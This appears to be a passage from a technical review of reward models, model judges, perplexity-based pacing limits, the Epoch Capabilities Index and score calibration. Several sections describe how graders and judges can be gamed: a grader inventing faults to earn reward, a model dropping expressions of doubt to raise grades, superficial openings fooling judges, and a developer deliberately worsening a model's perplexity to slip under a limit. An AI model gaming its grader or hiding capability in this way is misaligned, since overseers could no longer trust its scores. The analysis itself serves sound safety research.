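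Even when a scorer is trained on many subjects, optimising against it harder may help in some and hurt in others. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained an ordinary step scorer, as a baseline, on data from 14 subjects. When the number of sampled answers increased from 16 to 64, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.2% in business but fell from 60.7% to 57.1% in health. The drop in health is only five questions out of 140, so it could be chance.

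*ContextPRM* (2025) trains the scorer to judge whether steps fit together logically rather than whether each one is correct, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics. Coherence transfers between subjects more easily than factual knowledge, but a scorer trained this way could approve a coherent legal argument that starts from a statute that doesn't exist.

### Long traces and corrected mistakes

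Lee and colleagues question whether grading individual steps is worthwhile outside mathematics. They compared scorers that grade each step with scorers that give the whole trace one grade, testing a version of each that outputs a number directly and a version that writes a critique first.

In mathematics, direct scorers did better when they graded individual steps, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 subjects, that advantage disappeared, and the best scorer overall wrote a critique of the whole trace. The table shows how each scorer's gain over a majority vote correlated with the average number of steps in a subject's traces.

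| Scorer | Correlation of gain with trace length | Seconds per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace, direct | 0.316 | 0.0005 |
| Each step, direct | −0.058 | 0.0005 |
| Whole trace, with critique | 0.399 | 0.0571 |
| Each step, with critique | −0.608 | 0.0306 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in size to be statistically significant, and only the last one does. Long traces can still be expected to cause trouble, because each extra step is another chance for the scorer to make a mistake. A scorer that wrongly faults 2% of sound steps will fault something in 10% of sound five-step traces and 64% of sound fifty-step traces. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a step scorer's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while a whole-trace scorer's error stays below a fixed limit.

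Training data contributes to the problem. Step labels outside mathematics usually come from another model, and Lee and colleagues found that direct step scorers were very sensitive to errors added to the labels. For scorers that write critiques, the usual procedure keeps a training example only if the critique agrees with every step label. Long traces rarely pass that test, so the training data contains few of them.

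Step scorers also tend to reject traces that recover from a mistake, because their training data stops at the first bad step. In a human-labelled mathematics benchmark, 15.3% of traces contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer, and step scorers did particularly badly on these.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the developer wants to measure. In some of these traces the model corrects its mistakes, but others may reach the right answer by luck, and a grader of reasoning ought to reject the lucky ones. Lee and colleagues count rejecting either kind as an error because they test how well a scorer predicts the final answer, so their results favour whole-trace scorers for picking correct answers but not necessarily for judging reasoning. Step scorers don't have a clear advantage in judging reasoning either, since the two that Wang and colleagues tested tracked correct answers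 more closely than valid steps.

### DeepSeek's return to learned rewards

Besides reward hacking, *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) avoided learned rewards on reasoning tasks because retraining the reward models would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, adds that for step scorers in particular, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

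By November DeepSeek was using a learned grader as the reward for mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding final answers had left models prone to writing invalid proofs, and that many proof problems have no final answer to check. Their grader reads the whole proof, which avoids the need to define a step. It lists the proof's faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

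The grader learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, the team trained a second grader to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. The average quality score of the first grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but those scores came from the second grader, and the first had been trained to score highly with it.

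DeepSeek also accepted the retraining it had wanted to avoid. As the proof-writing model improved, the team updated the grader with new proofs that were hard to grade. To label a proof automatically, they generated several critiques and had the second grader check every reported fault. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or full marks if no critique found a real fault. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

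Results from outside the training process are the best evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to exploit flaws in its grader. Mathematicians marked its final proofs and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results show that a learned reward can work at scale if developers keep updating it, at least in a subject where experts agree on what counts as a mistake.

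*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains one model both to produce answers and to judge them. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring robust and requires only a small set of human annotations. But the same misconception could affect both the answer and the grade. Shao, Luo and colleagues had already found that their proof-writing model, when prompted to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to rate it correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws.

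### Grading with a reference answer or a rubric

A model judge can grade an answer on its own or compare it with a reference answer. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues removed both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from their labelling model's instructions. On the 30 traces the model had originally passed, its agreement with the human check fell from 83% to 7%, which means it now faulted nearly all the traces that the humans considered sound. Because the researchers removed both aids at once, the test doesn't show which mattered more.

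A reference answer makes it easier for a judge to tell whether an answer is right, but the judge may overlook a bad argument when the answer matches. Open-ended work may have no single correct answer, so developers often use a rubric instead.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, gives each question its own rubric of weighted items. A judge marks each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted marks form the reward. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives a weight of 3 to finding the governing statute, 2 to applying it to the facts and 1 to clear writing. A memo that applies the wrong statute might get 0, 0.5 and 1. A weighted average would then give it a third of the marks, even though it would be useless to the client. As with step scores, averaging can let good marks on minor items offset a fatal error.

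Some judges write a rubric, apply it and then give a verdict, but the rubric may be poor. Developers usually train these judges only on whether the verdict is right. In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out that such a judge can pick a winner first and then write a rubric to justify it. They tested each rubric by giving it to a second model, and rewarded the judge if that model also chose the better response.

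The table shows the results on three benchmarks of answers to questions about images, as percentages of correct choices. R1-Reward is another specialised judge.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 |
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| Qiu and colleagues' judge, rubrics not tested | 72.2 | 85.3 | 82.9 |
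| The same judge, rubrics tested | 75.2 | 85.6 | 82.9 |

Testing the rubrics added three points on the first benchmark and almost nothing on the others. Claude's accuracy varied more than that between benchmarks, by 16 points, and Claude was ten points behind R1-Reward on the second but slightly ahead on the third. A judge's accuracy on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even when all the tasks involve images.

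Rubrics can also help choose training data. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based judge to select examples for training software agents, and reports better results on held-out tasks. It notes that writing good rubrics is still largely manual.

### Length, style and tone

Model judges can respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as which answer comes first. When DeepSeek used a model to compare pairs of responses for training R1's helpfulness reward, it ran each comparison four times with the order chosen at random and averaged the results. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the whole dataset of 66,000 pairs.

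Balancing length only across the whole dataset can still leave opposite biases in different types of task, such as a preference for long answers to history questions and short answers to programming questions.

Step scorers have length biases too. *CoLD* (2025) developed a correction for mathematics, then applied it to VersaPRM in subjects including economics, biology and philosophy. Accuracy improved and the selected responses became shorter, which suggests the uncorrected scorer had favoured length for its own sake.

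Not every judge prefers longer text. In *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade thousands of correct mathematical traces from 1 to 5. Longer traces got slightly lower grades. The correlation between length and grade was −0.147 for traces from one model and −0.161 for traces from another. The rubric helps explain this because it penalises repetition and unnecessary content.

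The same rubric can favour a confident tone. Under it, the grader must treat frequent use of "wait" and "hold on" as warning signs and be strict about second-guessing. A trace that expresses no doubt avoids these penalties even if its confident tone is unjustified, while a trace that needed a check may be marked down for including it. If developers used this grade as a reward, a model could raise it by leaving out expressions of doubt.

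*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that superficial openings could make judges accept responses containing no solution, but that retrained judges had false acceptance rates near 0% in the same tests. Those rates apply to tricks the researchers already knew about. Reinforcement learning may produce others, so a judge used as a reward needs new tests as training proceeds.

### Evidence gain

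Mei and colleagues wanted a measure of reasoning quality that needs neither a step scorer nor a judge. Their idea is that a good solution should also be a good example to learn from. They show a trace to the model and measure how much likelier the model becomes to write high-quality solutions to other problems:

evidence gain = average of [log P(reference solution with the trace shown first) − log P(reference solution without it)]

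The average covers 100 reference problems. If showing a trace doubled the probability of every reference solution, the trace's evidence gain would be log 2, or about 0.69.

They tested the measure on traces from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Each model answered 3,000 mathematics questions eight times, and the researchers kept only the traces with correct answers, 12,251 from the smaller model and 16,910 from the larger. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each signal's ranking of the traces and the ranking by DeepSeek-V3.2's grades. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

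| Signal | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.147 | −0.161 |
| Log-probability | 0.129 | 0.178 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 0.079 | 0.109 |
| Evidence gain | 0.405 | 0.444 |

Evidence gain did much better than the other signals, although with a correlation of 0.4 it still ranks many traces in the wrong order. The comparison puts majority voting at a disadvantage because every trace has the correct answer. Agreement with the majority can then vary only between questions, so it can't separate a good trace from a bad one on the same question. The low figures for log-probability and voting don't measure how well those signals detect wrong answers.

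Evidence gain may also partly measure style. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference solutions and another DeepSeek model graded the traces, so a shared stylistic bias could raise the correlation. Among the eight qualities in the rubric, evidence gain correlated most with clarity (0.45) and least with completeness (0.27). Mei and colleagues instead attribute the low correlation with completeness to the fact that it varies little, since nearly all correct traces are complete.

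Calculating evidence gain for about 12,000 traces took roughly 80 hours on an H800, a data-centre chip, which is too slow for a training reward. The researchers found a way around this by showing the model a worked example before each training question. By Bayes' rule, the example multiplies the probability of each trace by

P(reference solution with the trace shown first) / P(reference solution without it)

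Traces with a high evidence gain therefore appear more often, and ordinary rewards for correct answers reinforce them more, without anyone having to calculate the gain.

The derivation assumes that seeing an unrelated question, without its solution, doesn't affect how the model answers. In a test, an unrelated question changed a trace's log-probability by 3.8% on average, which the researchers call negligible. But for a trace with a total log-probability of −500, a 3.8% change is about 19 nats, which changes the probability by a factor of more than 100 million. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason the method might work than as an exact description of what it does.

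Added to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.9% to 56.4% for the smaller model and from 65.3% to 67.8% for the larger. It added less than 5% to training time, and the models didn't need examples when tested. They also did slightly better on programming and general knowledge, though they had trained only on mathematics. The correlation between evidence gain and the judge's grades stayed at about 0.4 throughout training, so there was no sign that this amount of optimisation made the signal less reliable.

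### Agreement with human experts

The evidence-gain results depend on DeepSeek-V3.2's grades, so Mei and colleagues compared those grades with human ones. Four experts independently graded 100 traces from 1 to 5, using the model's rubric. The correlation between the model's grades and each expert's ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 and averaged 0.74. The experts agreed with one another to about the same degree.

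All 100 traces came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and had correct answers, so the comparison supports using this grader to rank a small model's correct mathematical solutions by how well they are presented. It doesn't test whether the grader can detect a persuasive wrong answer, or whether its scores would match lawyers' judgments of a legal argument.

The correlation also doesn't show that the model was as strict as the experts. If the model had graded every trace one point higher than they did, the correlation would be the same, but a developer who accepted every trace the model graded 4 or above would accept work that the experts rated 3.

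## Text prediction as a single measure of a model's ability

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to debate a number that measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. This number describes a whole model, whereas a judge's grade describes one answer or trace. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using the number to compare models from different companies and to limit how far companies go before safety research catches up.

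### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Training a language model has two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts, so the loss doesn't reflect anything the model learns later.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the sentence one token at a time, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms. If the probabilities were 0.5 for "really", 0.25 for "like" and 0.8 for "chocolate", the result would be

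log-perplexity = −(log 0.5 + log 0.25 + log 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77

This average is called the loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, here about 2.15, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both loss and perplexity indicate better prediction.

Loss has the same formula as average log-probability, the confidence measure, but with the opposite sign. Confidence is calculated on text the model wrote itself, so a model can raise it by repeating predictable phrases. A model can't lower its loss this way, because loss is calculated on text that someone else wrote.

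### Pachocki's case for shared limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most modern AI techniques use an ability that models gain by learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data. Tests of specific tasks soon become too easy for new models, while prediction loss has remained usable since GPT-3.5. In support, Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements on code from its internal codebase that it had held out of training. The German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them.

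| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful written reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

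Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of reasoning traces.

Pachocki considers this urgent because, when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

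This history suggests that lower loss brings new abilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict which ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that perhaps nobody is testing for it yet.

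He also names four weaknesses of the measure:

- Each company tests on its own data, so the results are not directly comparable.
- A loss figure doesn't tell anyone which tasks a model can do.
- Written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

Some of the uncertainty in any text is impossible to remove, so the share of avoidable loss that an improvement eliminates depends on the unknown minimum. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would eliminate half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.30.

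Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a document, for a total loss of 760 nats. If one splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.84, although they predict the document equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

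Newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their overall progress. Ivanov checked this with open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post from November 2026. Their perplexities on code, web text and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, so the choice of test data made little difference. However, outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test on its private code, and Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

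### Why loss fell faster in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how quickly OpenAI's loss has fallen (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to published data covering 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one.

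*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary from Techkoll, reports that METR puts the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

METR's graph doesn't show why part of the curve is so steep. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) suggests the fairly ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part partly reflects a company catching up, and extending it into the future would be a mistake.

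Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different datasets, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

### Similar loss, different ability

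Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: loss misses much of what makes models capable, developers can easily make it look worse than it should, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

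OpenAI's models illustrate the first of these drawbacks. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in loss, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training and the move to reasoning models.

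Ivanov estimated how much progress loss leaves out. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Here c is the yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov corrected the perplexities for differences between tokenizers. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores, and c was 6.9 points a year, compared with a total gain of 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened without any improvement in loss.

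Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the result also holds for closed models, which he considers far from certain. The real effect could be smaller, because a cap would give companies reason to put more money and staff into later training than they did during the period he studied, when they could also improve pretraining.

That shift is what Kaplan warns about, and it would make companies rely more on the methods most likely to cause reward hacking.

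### Making a model look worse

Under a limit on perplexity, a company whose model predicts text too well would benefit from a worse result.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, shows how easily a company could give a capable model a bad perplexity score. Its example is a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite.

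An auditor would spot that at once, but a less extreme version could also work. If a model with a loss of 0.76 learned to give a probability of one in a billion to the correct token in 1% of cases, its loss would rise to

0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.96

The model would then look weaker than GPT-4, although its predictions for the other 99% of tokens had not changed. This is a causal failure, because the score changes without a matching change in ability. It is also an adversarial failure if the company changes the score to evade the limit.

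Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and use extra training to try to recover hidden abilities. But it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have a legitimate reason to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if this raises the measured perplexity.

They also object that a limit could create what they call overhang, progress that companies have made but not yet used. If the limit stops large training runs but not research, better training methods will accumulate. A company that later breaks the limit, or steals the methods, could advance very quickly. At the rate METR measured for 2026, six months of unused progress could lower loss by up to 0.078, about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

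They still support the proposal, although they think other ways to slow AI development would be better. They think the limit would gain time, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs that time. The limit doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, but they still consider it useful because companies could add other limits later. They are less worried than Pachocki about comparing companies, since a third party could build a shared test set.

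The limit could be a useful first step if companies went on to limit later training and the accumulation of unused research. If they stopped there, it might do little. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as Li and colleagues found for analogical and inductive questions. A single number may therefore still describe a model, despite the debate over loss.

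The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes advantage of this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method, which uses item response theory, a set of statistical models that test designers use to compare people who answered different questions. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another, its slope, for how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

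score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The curve is S-shaped. The table shows the scores it predicts on three invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, for models with capabilities of 127 and 149. Lorica gives these figures for GPT-4o and o3.

| Benchmark difficulty | Capability 127 | Capability 149 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 99% |
| 140 | 21% | 71% |
| 180 | 0.5% | 4% |

Only the middle benchmark clearly separates the two models, because the easy one is nearly saturated and the hard one is too difficult for both. By fitting all the numbers together, Ho and colleagues can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks. They combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models without running new evaluations.

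They used the results to study and forecast progress. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. In simulations, the method could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

The ranking of models matched the researchers' experience of using them. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether one number is enough to describe a model's ability, because the method assumes that it is. Ho and colleagues call this assumption oversimplified. A stricter test would be to fit the numbers without some of the benchmark results and check how well they predict the missing ones.

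Small differences in the index may also mean little. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a two-point lead over another model could be noise.

### Where a benchmark departs from the trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress on four measures. Progress sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that models can complete half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

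The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also notes that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to detect.

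If the explanation is right, the general score measures how fast models are improving at what developers train them to do. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much where answers are harder to check, which would include most legal analysis.

A general trend can also combine different trends for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) separates the best ECI scores by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If we tracked only the best score from any company, these could look like repeated accelerations across the industry, even though each company had sped up once.

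Loss and the ECI also disagree about when progress accelerated.

| Period | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Fell slowly | Rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 |
| From February 2026 | Fell about seven times faster | No matching change |

METR has suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis from a less thoroughly reviewed research note. Models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. Capability tests let models write at length, so better use of those tokens can raise scores without lowering loss. Which of these two abilities OpenAI's models relied on more may have changed over time.

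### Which uses the evidence supports

These measures are best supported as a way to compare finished models. The ECI better indicates what a model can do, because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Loss is better for tracking pretraining within one company, as long as the test data stays the same.

A limit on loss needs other measurements alongside it, as Pachocki says in his proposal. Limiting the ECI instead would cover gains from reinforcement learning, but it would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on the benchmarks.

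Neither number can help choose among one model's answers, because the model's score is the same for all of them. The evidence also does not support using the ECI as a training reward. Ho and colleagues warn that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks without making them better overall, and rewarding a higher ECI would encourage this.

Even for comparing models, a general score is only a starting point when the model is needed for a particular job. KIberblick advises teams to choose models using test cases from their own work. It cites SWE-CoWork, a benchmark on which the best coding agents passed almost two-thirds of individual tests but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks.

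## Correcting a score for each kind of task

A law firm that tests a model on its own cases learns how often the model's legal answers are right. It can use the same checked answers to correct the model's confidence, or any other score, for legal work. The calculation stays the same, but the firm interprets the score differently for each type of task.

### Recalibration step by step

Recalibrating a score by task type takes four steps:

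1. Sort questions into task types, such as competition mathematics and legal analysis.
2. For each type, collect a sample of the model's answers with their scores, and check which answers are right.
3. Divide the sample into ranges of scores and calculate the share of right answers in each range. This gives a curve from score to accuracy.
4. For each new answer, identify the task type and replace the score with the accuracy on that type's curve.

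In the earlier example, answers scoring above 0.8 were right 90% of the time in mathematics and 50% in law. Recalibration turns these scores into 0.9 and 0.5. A developer who accepts any answer with at least an 80% chance of being right would then accept the mathematics answers and send the legal ones to a person.

A rising curve, like any rescaling, keeps answers within a task type in the same order. It helps a developer decide which answers to check, but not which of 16 answers to one legal question is best.

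The sample has to be fairly large. If the true accuracy in a range is 80%, the accuracy measured from 100 checked answers will usually be within eight percentage points of it. Ten ranges for each of 20 task types would therefore take 20,000 checked answers. A developer with less data can pull each estimate towards the pooled curve. For example, if only five of ten checked legal answers are right and the pooled accuracy is 82%, counting the pooled figure as 20 extra answers gives (0.82 × 20 + 5)/30, or 71%. The legal answers count for more as the developer checks more of them.

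### Multicalibration

Task types can overlap. A question about medical regulations belongs to both medicine and law, and the two curves may give it different probabilities. Multicalibration deals with this by requiring a single score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, credit the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). They measure the calibration error of a group g as

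error(g) = Σ P(score = v | g) × (v − P(correct | score = v, g))²

where the sum runs over all values v of the score. The score is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group,

error(g) ≤ α / P(g)

where P(g) is the group's share of all answers. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. If α is 0.001, a group with half of the answers can have an error of 0.002, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 4 percentage points between score and accuracy. A group with 1% of the answers can have an error of 0.1, or a typical gap of 32 points.

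A common method starts with the raw score and corrects it repeatedly. At each step, it finds the combination of group and score value where a correction would most reduce the average squared error, and replaces the score there with the actual accuracy. If 5% of all answers are medical answers with a score of 0.8, and only 60% of them are right, the method changes their score to 0.6. This lowers the average squared error by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. A later correction for law may disturb the one for medicine, but every correction lowers the overall error, so the process never returns to an earlier set of scores.

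Fedorova and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B's answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and two that ask for short factual answers, TriviaQA and PopQA. For the raw score, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". They grouped each benchmark's questions into 27 to 42 overlapping topics and tested the corrections on 14,609 answers not used for fitting. The table shows the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

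| Benchmark | Test answers | Model's accuracy | Raw score | One curve for the benchmark | Topic groups | Topic and trace groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4,126 | 83.3% | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3,438 | 75.4% | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 2,938 | 62.0% | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 4,107 | 21.1% | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Fitting a single curve produced most of the improvement. On MMLU, much of that gain came from learning the model's average accuracy, since giving every answer a probability of 83% would score about 0.139. Topic corrections mattered more for the topics where the single curve worked worst. On PopQA, the typical gap in the worst topic was about 66 percentage points with a single curve and about 30 with topic corrections.

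Even within a topic, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. After topic correction, 87 answers about computer security had confidence between 70% and 80%, and 74.7% of them were right. But in 34 of these cases, the model had seriously considered more than one answer in its reasoning trace, and only half of the 34 were right. Of the other 53, 90.6% were right.

Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the traces. A second model, Gemma4-31B, read each trace and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the trace expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. Adding these groups lowered the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15%. Trace groups alone did better than topic groups on three of the four benchmarks, but this advantage largely disappeared when the much smaller Qwen3-4B labelled the traces.

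### Rewards with different spreads

Differences between task types also matter when a developer trains one model on several types. Suppose the training data contains yes-or-no questions, rewarded 1 or 0, and summaries, rewarded 0.30 or 0.40 for overlap with a reference summary. If half of the answers of each type earn the higher reward, each yes-or-no answer differs from the average for its type by 0.5, and each summary by 0.05. If training used these differences without rescaling them, each yes-or-no answer would carry ten times the weight of each summary.

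GRPO avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, which gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both cases. But the division also magnifies trivial differences. Four summaries with rewards of 0.350, 0.350, 0.351 and 0.351 get advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, as if two were clearly good and two clearly bad.

Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, divide by a figure for the whole task type instead:

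task spread = √(average of σ² over the task type's questions)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for one question. If the task spread for summaries is 0.05, the four nearly identical summaries get advantages of only about ±0.01. This also reduces the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. If half of a task's questions have one correct answer in 16 and half have eight, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.4 instead of 3.9.

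Lv and colleagues trained on documents of up to 256,000 tokens, using nine task types, each with a different reward. They measured how much the average size of the advantages varied between task types, expressing the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. This was 0.54 with no division, 0.34 with division for each question and 0.18 with division for each task type.

The average score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on six benchmarks rose modestly, from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0. Its score rose from 65.1 to 69.6 on CorpusQA, which requires reasoning over many documents, but fell from 67.5 to 65.5 on the retrieval benchmark MRCR. The method also changed the weights of easy and hard questions, so normalisation may not account for the whole gain.

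Normalising rewards within a task type can also distort them. If a judge can hardly tell good summaries from bad ones, its rewards may vary little. Dividing by that small spread then gives the judge as much influence as an exact answer key. The spread can also be hard to estimate for rare tasks. Summaries make up 0.5% of Lv and colleagues' data, so a batch of 128 questions contains fewer than one on average. *GDPO*, a 2026 paper, addresses the related problem of normalising several rewards on the same task.

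Tasks with equal advantages can still influence training unequally. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models with GRPO on equal numbers of questions from each task. They measured each task's gradient, which determines how training on that task changes the model's parameters. The gradient's squared size was up to 15 times larger for programming than for mathematics, yet programming was among the tasks whose reward improved least. When they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons.

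Tasks also differ in how many of their questions provide any training signal. A question provides none if all its answers earn the same reward. If this happens on 80% of questions in one task and 20% in another, an equal mixture gives the second task four times as many useful questions. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by sampling until each task has its intended share of useful questions. It also gives more weight to tasks on which the model does badly or improves slowly. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Weighting by low reward alone worked less well, because nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst.

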